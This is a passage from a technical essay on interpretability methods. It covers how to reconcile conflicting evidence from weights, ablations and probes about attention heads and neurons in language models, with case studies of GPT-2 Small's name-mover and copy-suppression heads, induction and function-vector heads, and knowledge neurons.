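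The example also shows how weights and representations can seem to disagree. In the changed network, raising the first input by 1 moves the hidden activation by (2, 1), and the output weights recover that input by reading along (1, −1). The cosine similarity between these directions is only 0.32, so a researcher who compared them might conclude that later weights mostly ignore the variable, although the output depends on it completely. The dot product avoids this mistake because it measures the effect on the output. It is 2 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 1, the same as in the original network. A linear probe trained to predict the first input would also do well, since it would learn the direction (1, −1).

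The hidden layer may also carry parts of the input that the task doesn't require, as long as the output weights cancel them. A probe could then read a variable that has no influence on the answer. Braun and colleagues, for example, took a network that learns where items belong in a hierarchy and chose weights that solve the task perfectly while the items' hidden activations, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. The similarities between these activations then carry no information about the hierarchy. Conversely, two networks can have the same hidden activations and compute different functions, because their output weights can differ.

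Some constraints remove most of this freedom. Braun and colleagues proved that if the sum of the squared weights is as small as the task allows, the hidden layer's representation of the training inputs can only be rotated or reflected, which leaves the similarities between the represented inputs unchanged. The original network in the example meets this condition, with a sum of 4, while the changed network has a sum of 14. Networks that are robust to noise in their weights must also have representations that reflect the task. An error of 0.1 in an output weight for the first hidden unit changes the output for (1, 0) by 0.1 in the original network but by 0.2 in the changed one. Robustness to noise in the input and good generalization to new data do not impose the same constraint.

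Transformers have less freedom than these linear networks, because most choices of $Q$ no longer cancel when a nonlinear function stands between the two matrices. But Braun and colleagues found the same principles in simulations of nonlinear networks. And inside an attention head, no nonlinear function stands between the matrix that produces the head's internal values and the matrix that writes its output. Two heads can therefore have the same OV matrix and the same effect on the model but different internal values, so different internal values are not evidence that the heads do different things. Comparing their OV matrices avoids this problem.

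## How to compare the evidence and find the source of a contradiction

Two heads with different internal values but the same OV matrix seem to contradict each other only if you compare their internal values instead of their OV matrices. Many conflicts between weights, ablations and probes also come from comparing the wrong quantity. The easiest way to avoid them is to decide what would count as a conflict before seeing the results.

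### Writing the predictions down first

A label such as "name mover" predicts nothing in particular until someone ties it to measurements. The Mechanistic Validity project asks researchers for a rule that connects the name to observable conditions. It also asks them to say in advance which result would count against the label, with the metric, the cut-off and the dataset. For head 9.9 of GPT-2 Small, the statement might look like this (the cut-offs are only examples):

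| Evidence | Measurement | Supports the label | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Share of names that the OV matrix maps to a top-five logit for the same name | Above 90 per cent | Below 50 per cent |
| Ablation | Fall in the logit difference when the head writes its mean over IOI sentences, with later components fixed | Above 0.5 | Below 0.1 |
| Activations | Rise in another name's logit when part of the head's output comes from a sentence with that answer | Above 0.5 | Below 0.1 |

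Results between the two cut-offs are inconclusive. Without cut-offs, a researcher can explain away almost any result. For example, they can say the mechanism is "distributed" if removing the head has little effect, or that the head is "general-purpose" if removing it also harms other tasks.

Jiang and Zhang (2026), in *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, wrote down their main predictions before studying Mamba, a family of language models that carry a compressed running state through the text instead of attending to earlier tokens. One prediction was that, for at least three of four existing measures, the top tenth of units would have a Jaccard similarity above 0.4 with the top tenth selected by their own probe. The similarities were 0.07 to 0.15, and they reported that the prediction had failed. Chance gives about 0.05, so someone without a written prediction might have presented 0.15 as a modest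 success.

The results have to fit a single account of the component. *Interpretive Validity*, a May 2026 page from Mechanistic Validity, calls this criterion narrative coherence and requires the account to be consistent with the component's weights, the interventions on it and the geometry of its activations. According to the page, a failure is easy to miss because each kind of evidence can look clean by itself.

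The project defines this criterion in two ways, and only the first tests a label. The second, in Mechanistic Validity's *Narrative Coherence*, concerns only a paper's wording. For example, authors whose evidence shows that a head encodes a name must not write that it "implements" name moving. Checking this takes no experiment, and a paper that passes could still present contradictory evidence from weights and ablations.

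### Comparing like with like

Results from different token positions can differ without any conflict, and so can results from different models, kinds of sentence or output measures.

A mismatch in the unit of analysis is easier to overlook. Mechanistic Validity's *How to Run a Convergence Check* includes a template for comparing lists of important components. In its sample entries, the lists from weights and gradients contain only heads, while the list from interchange interventions includes a whole MLP layer. An MLP layer can't appear on a list of heads, so including it lowers the similarity between the lists no matter how the model works.

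Interventions with the same name can also be different operations. In Mamba, a gate determines how strongly each token writes into the running state. One of Jiang and Zhang's interventions sets the gate's entire value to zero in Mamba-1, but in Mamba-2 it removes only the part that depends on the input and leaves a learned constant in place. On the first few tokens of a text, it raised the loss by 1.71 in a large Mamba-1 model and by 0.03 in a Mamba-2 model of similar size. These two figures aren't enough to tell how much of the gap comes from the architecture and how much from the milder intervention.

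Researchers also need to test each method on a case with a known answer. If a subspace search finds nothing in head 9.9, they can run the same code on the residual stream after layer 8, where Makelov and colleagues found the position of the subject's name with an IIA of about 75 per cent. If the search fails there too, its failure on head 9.9 is very weak evidence about that head. The method should also return no result where there is nothing to find, such as in an untrained copy of the model. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) lists the lack of this second kind of check among the field's common pitfalls.

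The choice of control can decide the result of an ablation experiment. Jiang and Zhang tested whether a Mamba-1 model and a Mamba-2 model could retrieve a fact planted in a text of 1,024 tokens. Both models succeeded in all 30 trials, but failed in all of them after the researchers ablated the "specialists", units whose gates respond selectively to the start of the text. Ablating the same number of random units did no harm in either model. The researchers then ablated other units with strong gate activity, taking as many from each layer as there were specialists. The Mamba-2 model still succeeded every time, but the Mamba-1 model failed every time. This showed that retrieval in the Mamba-1 model also depended on units other than the specialists, which the random control had not revealed.

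### Comparing the overlap with chance

When two methods each produce a list of important heads, researchers usually compare the lists by Jaccard similarity. Mechanistic Validity calls 0.7 or more strong convergence, 0.4 to 0.7 moderate, 0.1 to 0.4 weak, and anything below 0.1 near zero. Another of its pages puts the threshold for strong convergence at 0.6 and treats values below 0.3 as a warning. Neither set of thresholds accounts for the length of the lists.

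If two methods each pick a share $p$ of the heads at random, they agree on a share $p^2$, and together they pick $2p - p^2$. Their Jaccard similarity is therefore about

$$\frac{p^2}{2p - p^2} = \frac{p}{2 - p}$$

When each list contains 29 of GPT-2 Small's 144 heads, as under the project's protocol, randomly chosen lists have an average Jaccard overlap of about 0.11, which is above the threshold for near-zero agreement.

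It is more informative to ask how often chance would produce the overlap. For lists of $a$ and $b$ heads out of $N$, the probability of sharing at least $x$ is

$$P(X \ge x) = \sum_{i \ge x} \frac{\binom{a}{i}\binom{N-a}{b-i}}{\binom{N}{b}}$$

With $N = 144$, this gives:

| Heads on each list | Heads shared | Jaccard similarity | Chance of sharing at least this many (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 | 6 | 0.12 | 56 |
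| 29 | 8 | 0.16 | 19 |
| 29 | 12 | 0.26 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.2 |

All four rows fall into the project's "weak" band, although the result in the first row is what we would expect by chance and the result in the last row would almost never occur by chance.

Comparing the overlap with that of random lists drawn from all 144 heads may still be too lenient. If both methods tend to pick heads from the last six layers for some reason unrelated to the task, a fair comparison draws the random lists from only the 72 heads in those layers. The chance that two random lists of ten share at least four heads then rises from 0.2 to 2.7 per cent.

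Matched comparisons also matter when studying representations, as Jiang and Zhang's study of Mamba-2 shows. They identified "dual" heads, whose gates respond to exactly two kinds of boundary token, usually including the start of a text and a line break. These heads responded to the two kinds in very similar ways, with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to 0.90, compared with 0.53 to 0.54 for the specialists. But random heads, matched for number and depth, reached 0.82 to 0.86, so the similarity is much less distinctive than the comparison with specialists alone would suggest. The researchers added this control during revision, after the main experiments.

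A chance-level overlap between two lists doesn't show that either is wrong. In the larger Mamba-2 model, Jiang and Zhang compared the list of specialists with an equally long list of the heads with the strongest gate activity. Each list had 254 of the model's 5,120 heads, and they shared 13, compared with about 12.6 expected by chance. Yet ablating either list raised the loss on the first tokens of a text by more than ablating random heads did, by 1.70 for the specialists and 2.40 for the other list.

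To find out whether the 13 shared heads were responsible, the researchers ablated the rest of each list separately. Ablating the remaining specialists still had an effect of 0.82, but the rest of the other list had no clear effect, so most of that list's effect had come from the shared heads. When the model had to predict line breaks, both remainders had an effect (6.58 and 1.68). Researchers should therefore test the heads that only one method found before discarding them, which takes just two more ablations.

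### Agreement that is too general

Two methods can agree far more often than chance and still provide little evidence for a label, if both favour heads that matter for every task. Campbell and Fiske (1959) addressed the same problem in psychology in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*. They required a personality test to agree with other methods of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and to agree less with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

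They gave the example of a 1934 study in which schoolchildren rated their classmates and also took a word-association test. Ratings of courtesy correlated 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but only 0.13 with courtesy as measured by the association test. The ratings seem to have reflected a general opinion of the classmate, or some other feature of the rating method, much more than courtesy. Someone who saw only the 0.74 might have concluded that courteous children tend to be honest.

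For networks, the tasks take the place of the traits. Mechanistic Validity suggests comparing the agreement between two methods on one task with their agreement across tasks, and choosing a second task that is fairly similar. Subject-verb agreement is a better comparison for IOI than arithmetic, since both language tasks require the model to keep track of who does what. Suppose a researcher has a list of heads from ablations on IOI and compares it with three others. Two invented outcomes show what to look for:

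| Compared with the ablation list for IOI | Similarity, first outcome | Similarity, second outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Weight list for IOI | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| Weight list for subject-verb agreement | 0.33 | 0.12 |
| Ablation list for subject-verb agreement | 0.50 | 0.20 |

Ablations and weights agree equally well on IOI in both columns. In the first column, they agree almost as well when the tasks differ, so the model probably uses the shared heads for everything, and the 0.35 doesn't justify giving them a label that mentions names. In the second column, the agreement is specific to IOI.

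Campbell and Fiske also saw the reliability and validity of a test as two ends of a scale. Agreement between very similar methods shows that a measurement is repeatable, while agreement between very different methods is evidence that it measures the intended thing. Zero ablation and mean ablation are similar methods, so their agreement mainly shows reliability. Agreement between a weight analysis and an ablation is much better evidence of validity.

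### When the methods disagree

Philosophers use "robustness" for the idea that a hypothesis gains support when methods with different assumptions agree on it. In *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, Stegenga (2009) objects that such agreement is rare in practice, and that when methods disagree, robustness is "worse than useless", because using several methods created the problem.

His example is influenza. Clinicians tended to think it spreads only by contact, because outbreaks rarely cover long distances and staff seldom catch it unless they care closely for a patient. Some virologists thought it could travel through the air, citing mathematical models and a case in which one passenger infected many others on a grounded aeroplane. Gathering more evidence of either kind would not have helped anyone decide how to weigh one kind against the other.

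Stegenga distinguishes inconsistency, where one method supports a claim and another supports its negation, from incongruity, where the results are about different things and can't be compared without further assumptions. Researchers who study networks have an advantage over epidemiologists here, because they can often make the comparison exact. Suppose a head's OV table shows that attending fully to "Mary" adds 10 to the logit of "Mary", and in a particular sentence the head puts a tenth of its attention there. The head should then directly add 1.0 to that logit, and ablating it with later components fixed should remove about 1.0 (allowing for the normalisation, and for whatever the head copies from other tokens). If the ablation removes only 0.2, the results are inconsistent, and the table poorly describes what the head does in that sentence.

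Counting the results on each side won't settle a contradiction. If three ablation results disagree with one result from the weights, the same error could affect all three ablations. Stegenga and Menon argue in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that methods with different assumptions may still not be independent enough for their agreement to provide strong support.

In *Against methodological gambling*, Trpin recommends withholding judgement when methods disagree. *Robust and Discordant Evidence* (2022), a reply to Stegenga, defends robustness as an aim of inquiry, which makes a conflict a reason to keep investigating. The two attitudes are compatible. Stegenga is right that agreement can't show which result to give up, but a new experiment often can if the rival accounts predict different outcomes.

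Until someone runs that experiment, Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict* page would call the claim underdetermined. It asks for the competing accounts, the evidence for each, the reason why the evidence doesn't separate them, and an experiment that would. One of its examples is a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. The circuit may keep track of which variable belongs to which argument, or it may copy from a fixed distance back. Patching fits both, but the two accounts predict different outputs if one changes the order of the variable names relative to the arguments. (The page attributes this circuit to GPT-2 Small, although the study it cites is about a four-layer transformer with only attention layers, so even the model is worth checking.)

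Mechanistic Validity's *How to Handle Instrument Disagreement* sorts disagreements into four types and gives a likely cause for each. The types are a useful starting point, though the suggested causes are sometimes too quick:

| Disagreement | The project's likely cause | Another possibility |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of ablation has an effect and resampling has none | The replacement disturbed the model, so trust resampling | The model needs a constant that the component always writes, and resampling preserves it |
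| Ablations and gradient scores select some heads, weights select others | One method is wrong, or both are right about different things | Chance, or lists of different units |
| IIA is high, but ablation does nothing | The component represents the variable, but another route does the work | Backup components cover for the ablation but not for the swap |
| Ablating the circuit does harm, but the circuit alone can't do the task | The circuit is incomplete | Ablating everything else puts the model into states it never reaches |

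In the third row, the project would by default describe the component as representing a variable without being part of the causal mechanism. That default is hard to accept, because a high IIA means that swapping part of the component's activation changed the model's answers.

For the second row, the project recommends an interchange intervention on both lists. According to the guide, the weight method was wrong if the heads it selected do no better than a random direction. But an interchange intervention measures changes in the output, so a head with unused capacity would also do no better than a random direction, even if the weights describe it perfectly. A more direct test is to set the head's attention by hand. If its OV matrix copies names, forcing all of its attention onto "Mary" should raise the logit of "Mary", even if the head never attends there without the intervention.

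### A contradiction about head 9.9

To illustrate its coherence criterion, Mechanistic Validity describes a hypothetical result for head 9.9. The head's weights can copy, and ablating it harms performance on IOI, but swapping a subspace of its activation between sentences does not change the answer in the way the name-mover label predicts. This combination of results is not one of the project's four types. The 2022 results for the actual head showed no such conflict. Wang and colleagues found that its output lay along the directions of the names it attended to.

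An apparent contradiction may come only from measuring the two experiments differently. Suppose the logit for "Mary" is 3.5 higher than the logit for "John", and the head contributes 1.0 of that difference. The swap makes the head write "John" instead of "Mary", so its contribution changes from +1.0 to −1.0 and the difference falls to 1.5. The model still answers "Mary", because other heads still raise its logit relative to "John". IIA counts only whether the answer changes, so the swap is scored as a failure, although the head did exactly what the label predicts. The researcher should therefore first measure both experiments in logits.

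Suppose the problem remains, so that the swap doesn't raise the other name's logit at all. There are at least four explanations:

- The search failed. The name is in the head's output, but the learned subspace missed it, perhaps because it had too few dimensions.
- Later heads compensate. The swap does make the head write the other name, but later heads write against that name, as the negative name movers could. Ablation still does harm because the right name loses support.
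- The variable is a position. The head writes something like "the answer is the first name", and later heads use this to select the name. Its ability to copy names would then be unused capacity.
- The head copies anything. It treats names like any other token and may spread each token over all 64 of its internal dimensions, so a search for a few directions reserved for names finds little.

To separate these, the researcher needs a source sentence whose names and answer position both differ from those in the base sentence. The base sentence is still the one about Mary and John, where the answer is the first name. The source could be "When Tom and Alice went to the park, Tom threw a ball to", where the answer, "Alice", is the second name. The researcher swaps only the learned subspace, then the head's whole output, and records which name's logit rises each time. "Later fixed" means all later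 components keep their values from the base run.

| Explanation | Subspace swapped, later fixed | Whole output swapped, later fixed | Whole output swapped, later free | Does the head copy tokens that are not names? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The search failed | None | "Alice" | "Alice" | No |
| Later heads compensate | "Alice" | "Alice" | None | No |
| The variable is a position | None | None | "John" | No |
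| The head copies anything | None | "Alice" | "Alice" | Yes |

These are predictions derived from what each explanation claims. The third row predicts "John" because the source's position signal, "the answer is the second name", points to "John" in the base sentence. The signal has this effect only if later heads can respond. Compensation also requires later heads to respond, but it hides the effect, so the two explanations predict opposite patterns. The first and last rows make the same prediction for every swap, so the researcher can tell them apart only by using inputs without names, for instance by testing whether the head also copies on repeated sequences of random tokens.

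The best first test is to swap the head's whole output and let later components respond. It needs no training, and a rise in "John" would favour the position account. It would also help to swap the outputs of other heads in the same layer, to see how large a change an arbitrary head produces.

More than one explanation can be true at once. If the search failed and later heads also compensate, the three swaps would give "none", "Alice" and "none", which matches no row. The researcher should then find a better subspace, using the second column to check it, before returning to compensation. If swapping the whole output has no effect in either condition, none of the four explanations is enough, and the researcher should recheck the ablation result, which may have come from a replacement that disturbed the model.

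Repeating a search raises the chance that a worthless result will appear to work. If each of 20 worthless searches has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to work, and the searches are independent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will. Researchers therefore need to test the subspace they select on sentences they didn't use to select it. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) addresses the same problem with uncertainty estimates that remain valid when researchers check their results as they go and use them to choose the next test.

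### Stating the assumptions

Each explanation in that diagnosis challenges an assumption that papers often leave unstated. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, want authors to list such assumptions in a numbered section, test or stress each core assumption or say what would count against it, and explain how the conclusions would change if it failed. One assumption in activation patching is that the patch does not activate parallel routes. A subspace search assumes that the optimiser finds a real match rather than an accidental one. An ablation that follows a probe assumes that the ablation removes the whole variable, which researchers can check by refitting the probe after the ablation.

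The evidence that papers neglect these assumptions is weaker than it looks. Lin and Liu report that none of 30 papers had a dedicated section on them, but the people who coded the papers had read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they would have missed any such section in the main text. In a smaller audit that did cover main texts, none of ten papers had one, although six discussed some assumptions. Lin and Liu chose those ten deliberately, and only one person coded them. The proposal doesn't depend on these counts, because researchers can use a list of assumptions to decide where to look when two results disagree.

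Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, similarly use the terms of causal inference to ask authors to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would reveal it, and the set of explanations that their tests can't tell apart. Stating the quantity would by itself resolve some apparent contradictions, since probes and ablations measure different quantities. To illustrate explanations that tests can't tell apart, they describe two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but respond differently to a magnet. The four explanations for head 9.9 also can't be told apart until someone swaps the whole output.

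Joshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about claims about a single prompt, such as what the model would have answered if a certain activation had been different. They consider these claims largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. That seems too strong when the change is fully specified, since one can rerun the prompt with the new activation and see the answer. It is harder to know what the change means, for example whether it altered only the name.

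Lan and colleagues start from the dispute over group multiplication and propose going further than disclosure. They want a public platform where researchers post replications, negative results and criticisms of published work, and a system that traces each claim to the experiments and assumptions behind it. Over time, good practice on the platform would become guidelines for auditors.

That dispute does not fit their case well. Better records would have made the two accounts easier to compare, and someone might have noticed the gap sooner. But every network in the later study had the properties that the two teams had reported, so auditing those properties would not have revealed the gap. Finding it took a new hypothesis and a test that could distinguish it from the old ones. Lan and colleagues warn against treating guidelines as a definitive checklist, because a study that passes one can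 look more rigorous than it is.

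## Explaining the contradiction or changing the component's label

A researcher who knows why two results disagree still has to decide what to call the component. Mechanistic Validity describes this as a choice between explaining the failed test and revising the label. There are more options than that, because one can revise a label in several ways or put off the decision:

| Response | Evidence it requires | Example |
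|---|---|---|
| Keep the label and add an explanation | A separate measurement showing that the proposed cause is large enough | Ablating the name movers does little harm because backup heads take over |
| Restrict the label to certain inputs or tasks | Success inside a stated boundary and failure outside it | A head copies repeated text but contributes little to learning a task from examples |
| Replace the label | A new label that covers both the old results and the contradictory ones, and correctly predicts others | Head 10.7, once a "negative name mover", suppresses copying in general |
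| Split the label | Inputs or interventions that separate the functions | Of the heads that respond to a task, some write towards the answer and others against it |
| Withhold the label | Two accounts that fit every result so far, and an experiment that would separate them | Two algorithms for XOR fit the same six neurons |

An added explanation has to match the size of the discrepancy. If a head's weights imply that it adds 1.0 to the logit difference, but ablating it lowers that difference by only 0.3 and later heads compensate for just 0.2, half of the predicted effect is still unexplained.

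If researchers restrict a component's label to certain inputs, they must be able to identify those inputs without looking at the test result. They can test "this head moves names in sentences that mention two people" on new sentences, but not "this head moves names wherever the test succeeds", because the test result determines which sentences that label covers.

Researchers who withhold a label can still report what their tests showed. Under Mechanistic Validity's *Criterion V2*, they should weaken a claim until the tests they have run support it. In its example, the only evidence for the claim that an MLP layer causes subject-verb agreement is a single zero ablation. The page weakens this to a claim about what the layer represents. But an ablation gives no evidence about what a layer represents, and the page's own rules for such a claim require a comparison with a random baseline, which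 the example lacks. The evidence supports only the claim that setting the layer to zero changes how the model handles agreement.

### Head 10.7 and copy suppression

Wang and colleagues called heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 Small negative name movers because overwriting what they send to the logits made the model prefer the correct name more strongly. The weights also supported this label. When the researchers reversed the sign of the OV matrix, the heads passed their copying test 98 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent for an average head.

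It was still puzzling that head 10.7 regularly writes against right answers, since training rewards them. Wang and colleagues speculated that such heads help the model hedge, because a confident mistake increases the loss much more than a cautious one. It was also puzzling that the head does something similar where there are no names. On a repeating sequence of random tokens, it lowers the logit of the token that would continue the repetition, which is the reverse of what an induction head does. It ranks first among the model's heads on this measure as well as on the IOI task.

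McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, proposed a single account of both behaviours:

1. Earlier components predict that a token from the context will come next. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. The head attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes other tokens, such as "war", more probable.

In an IOI sentence, the earlier components are the name movers and the token they copy is "Mary". Copying is correct in this case, so suppressing it makes the prediction worse. On ordinary text, copying is often wrong, and the head lowers the model's loss on average.

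To check this on ordinary text, McDougall and colleagues took the 5 per cent of predictions in a large sample of web pages where the head helped most, which accounted for half of its total benefit. They sampled from these and counted a case as showing all three steps if the same token from the context was among the model's ten most likely predictions just before the head, among the two tokens the head attended to most, and among the ten whose logits it lowered most. 80 per cent of the sampled cases met these criteria. For example, the head suppresses a third "Adobe" after "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", where the next word is "passwords".

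The weights should show the second and third steps. For the third, the researchers computed an OV table:

$$W_U\, W_{OV}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

They used the output of the first MLP layer, $\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$, instead of the bare embedding because later layers of GPT-2 Small seem to use this output to identify tokens. Deleting the embedding from the residual stream after that layer lowers the loss slightly, from 3.047 to 3.044. For 84.7 per cent of the vocabulary, attending to a token puts that token among the ten whose logits fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the". On real text, the figure was 78.2 per cent for tokens that received at least a tenth of the head's attention, so the table describes fairly well what the head does in practice.

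For the second step, the query should contain the token that the model is about to predict, so the researchers put the unembedding vectors on the query side:

$$W_U\, W_{QK}\, \text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

In 95.7 per cent of the rows, the predicted token matched itself more strongly than any other token in the vocabulary. The match was much weaker when the researchers put current tokens on the query side instead, and a duplicate-token head showed the opposite pattern. Without these comparisons, the first result could have been trivial, because GPT-2 Small uses the same matrix to read tokens in and to score them at the end, and a head that looks for repeats of the current token might produce much the same table.

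### How much of the head the new label explains

McDougall and colleagues then removed everything from the head's direct effect on the output except the proposed mechanism. They kept contributions only from the 5 per cent of context tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. From each of these, they kept only the part that lowered the token's own logit. They compared the result with mean-ablating the head, using the average KL divergence from the original predictions:

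$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{mechanism kept}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{head ablated}}}$$

If ablating the head shifts the predictions by 0.100 and keeping the mechanism reduces the shift to 0.023, the mechanism explains 77 per cent of the head's effect. The measured figure was 76.9 per cent. Restricting only what the head writes preserved 81.1 per cent of the effect, and restricting only the tokens it reads preserved 95.2 per cent.

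For small changes, KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits, so an account that misses half of the head's effect everywhere would still score 75 per cent. The score of 76.9 per cent therefore does not mean that the mechanism reproduces three quarters of what the head writes. On a measure that grows in proportion to the change, the score would be about 52. McDougall and colleagues also measured the absolute change in loss, which is roughly proportional to the change in the logits, and got 45 per cent. (For the average loss, where increases and decreases cancel, the figure was 82.) Another reason they offer for the low figure is that the head changes the logits of some improbable tokens, which affects the loss but hardly affects the KL divergence.

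The baseline is also above zero, because the same procedure explained more than 50 per cent of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers. Head 10.7 had the highest score, but much of its 76.9 per cent must come from how much of a head's effect the procedure preserves.

A stricter version, which recomputed the head's attention using only how strongly the model was predicting each context token, explained only 25 per cent. The researchers raised this to 61 per cent by also counting predictions of related words, such as "prison" for "prisons", and by fitting two numbers for every token in the vocabulary, about 100,000 numbers in total. They tested this version on text they had not used for fitting. There is also separate evidence for counting related words. When the attended token was among the ten most suppressed tokens but was not the most suppressed, the most suppressed token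 was a related form of it in 90 per cent of cases. The fitted numbers have no such support, and they don't explain why the head attends more to some predicted tokens than to others.

The new label explained part of the self-repair in the IOI circuit. If the name movers no longer predict "Mary", there is nothing to suppress, so the negative heads should attend to "Mary" less and lower its logit less. A head whose contribution to the logit difference goes from −1.0 to −0.3 has made up 0.7 of the lost logit difference without supporting the right answer. When McDougall and colleagues ablated the name movers, heads 10.7 and 11.10 together accounted for 39 per cent of the repair by later heads. In another test, they replaced only the name movers' input to the negative heads with activations from sentences with unrelated names. The negative heads then attended almost equally to the right name and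 the subject. The backup name movers need a different explanation because they respond in the opposite way, attending less to a name while the name movers are copying it.

The account is incomplete even on IOI. The head's attention should depend on the part of the name movers' output that lies along the direction for "Mary", but the rest of their output influenced it slightly more. The researchers don't know what the rest represents.

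They also don't know why such heads form. Wang and colleagues guessed that the head might curb overconfidence. McDougall and colleagues' measurements give this some support, since head 10.7 lowers overconfidence while most heads raise it. But they also report that removing the head's direct effect moves the model from overconfident to underconfident, the opposite of what those measurements imply. They caution that any effect on confidence may be incidental.

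The head might instead suppress careless copying by earlier heads. In models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) identified the head that most suppresses a wrongly repeated name and traced it back through training. Suppression developed after copying. This order fits the second theory, but we would also expect it if the heads form to curb overconfidence, since a model has to become confident first.

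The new name can also be applied too broadly. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) uses it for small networks in which the suppressing head works in parallel with the copying head. The suppressing head therefore never receives the copy and can't respond to it, so the first of the three steps is missing. The two mechanisms have similar effects, but evidence about one is only weak evidence about the other.

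### Induction heads and function-vector heads

Given the prompt "hot: cold, tall: short, up:", a language model will usually answer "down". This is in-context learning, because the model infers the task from the prompt without any change to its weights. Researchers have credited it to two kinds of attention head.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. The researchers studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 head ablations. Induction heads formed early in training, just as in-context learning improved sharply. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the improvement shifted to match. In small models, ablating the heads greatly reduced in-context learning.

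"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" calls its evidence preliminary. For large models, it rates the support for the claim that induction heads account for most in-context learning as only medium and correlational. It measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, and distinguishes this from learning a task from a few examples.

Researchers identified function-vector heads with a different experiment. They score a head by averaging its output over many prompts for one task, such as giving antonyms. They then insert this average into a prompt with shuffled example answers and measure how much the probability of the right answer rises.

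Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. In seven models, the top 2 per cent of heads by one score included none of the top 2 per cent by the other, and in the rest the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. The lack of overlap in those seven models is weak evidence that the two kinds are distinct, because lists this short often share no heads by chance. Pythia-70M has 48 heads, so each list contains only one, and even in a model with 1,024 heads, two random lists of 20 share none about two times in three. The two scores are also related. In most models, function-vector heads rank around the 90th to 95th percentile by induction score, and induction heads rank similarly high by function-vector score.

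This relation matters for ablations. When Yin and Steinhardt ablated the top induction heads, accuracy on few-shot tasks fell by more than it did with random heads. But some of those heads also had high function-vector scores. So they repeated the experiment and spared the top 2 per cent of the other kind each time:

| Heads ablated | Few-shot accuracy | Advantage of later tokens over earlier ones |
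|---|---|---|
| Induction heads, sparing top function-vector heads | Falls about as much as with random heads in models above 1 billion parameters | Falls more, in models above 345 million parameters |
| Function-vector heads, sparing top induction heads | Falls substantially | Falls less |

Much of the conflict with the 2022 paper therefore comes from using one term for two measurements. However, the gap in the last column narrows as models grow.

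The comparison of few-shot accuracy is also biased towards function-vector heads, because their score measures a causal effect on few-shot tasks, whereas the induction score only measures where a head attends on random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, which rules out the crudest form of circularity, but heads chosen for helping with some few-shot tasks are still likely to help with others. Sparing the mixed heads shows that the model can do without the purely inductive ones, but the mixed heads' own ability to do induction may still matter.

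The label "induction head" is best narrowed to mean a head that continues repeated text and helps to predict later tokens, without the claim that such heads do most few-shot learning. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) makes a similarly limited claim, that induction circuits play a causal part in in-context learning. Ablating the top induction head had a significant effect on a copying task in three small models but little effect in the GPT-2 family. In Pythia-70M, ablating the MLP layer at the same depth did more harm than ablating the head (2.16 against 1.41). Since the task was copying, even the paper's claim about in-context learning is a little broad.

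The label "function-vector head" may need to be split. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) selected heads in three Pythia models by how strongly they respond to the example answers, and found that some write towards the correct prediction while others oppose it. A score based only on the size of a head's response would give both the same label. The label also doesn't cover every head that carries a task. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied prompts such as "1+1=3, 2+2=5", where the model has to add 1 to the usual answer. The heads that supplied the extra 1 were arranged like an induction circuit but passed on an operation instead of a token, and none of them were on the list of function-vector heads.

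A head's label can also depend on when in training it is measured. In seven Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 training steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many of the eventual function-vector heads had high induction scores at first, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, while no head changed from a function-vector head to an induction head.

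There are two possible explanations for this, and it is too early to choose between them. Induction may be an early stage that some heads pass through, or the heads may combine induction with another mechanism and score lower on induction because their attention is now more varied. The first explanation doesn't account for function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. The second doesn't easily explain why it does harm to ablate function-vector heads that have little to do with induction. Yin and Steinhardt suggest removing induction heads during training and checking whether function-vector heads still form. If they form just as well, induction is not a necessary stage.

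### The word "knowledge" in "knowledge neurons"

Researchers reported in 2022 that they could trace a fact such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa" to between two and five MLP neurons, which they called knowledge neurons, and that setting these neurons to zero made the right answer less probable. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, accept that such neurons affect the output but object to the word "knowledge".

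Niu and colleagues ran the same search in BERT for the agreement between "this" or "these" and the noun that follows. They found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero made plural words less probable, including "two", "both" and "several", which weren't used in the search. But it also lowered the probability of "scattered", which isn't a plural word. "Scattered rioting" is grammatical, though "scattered" occurs more often with plural nouns. They conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than a rule of grammar.

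The effects were also small. Suppressing the neurons overturned at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices on the grammar tests. For facts, earlier researchers had found that such edits succeeded between 2 and 48 per cent of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

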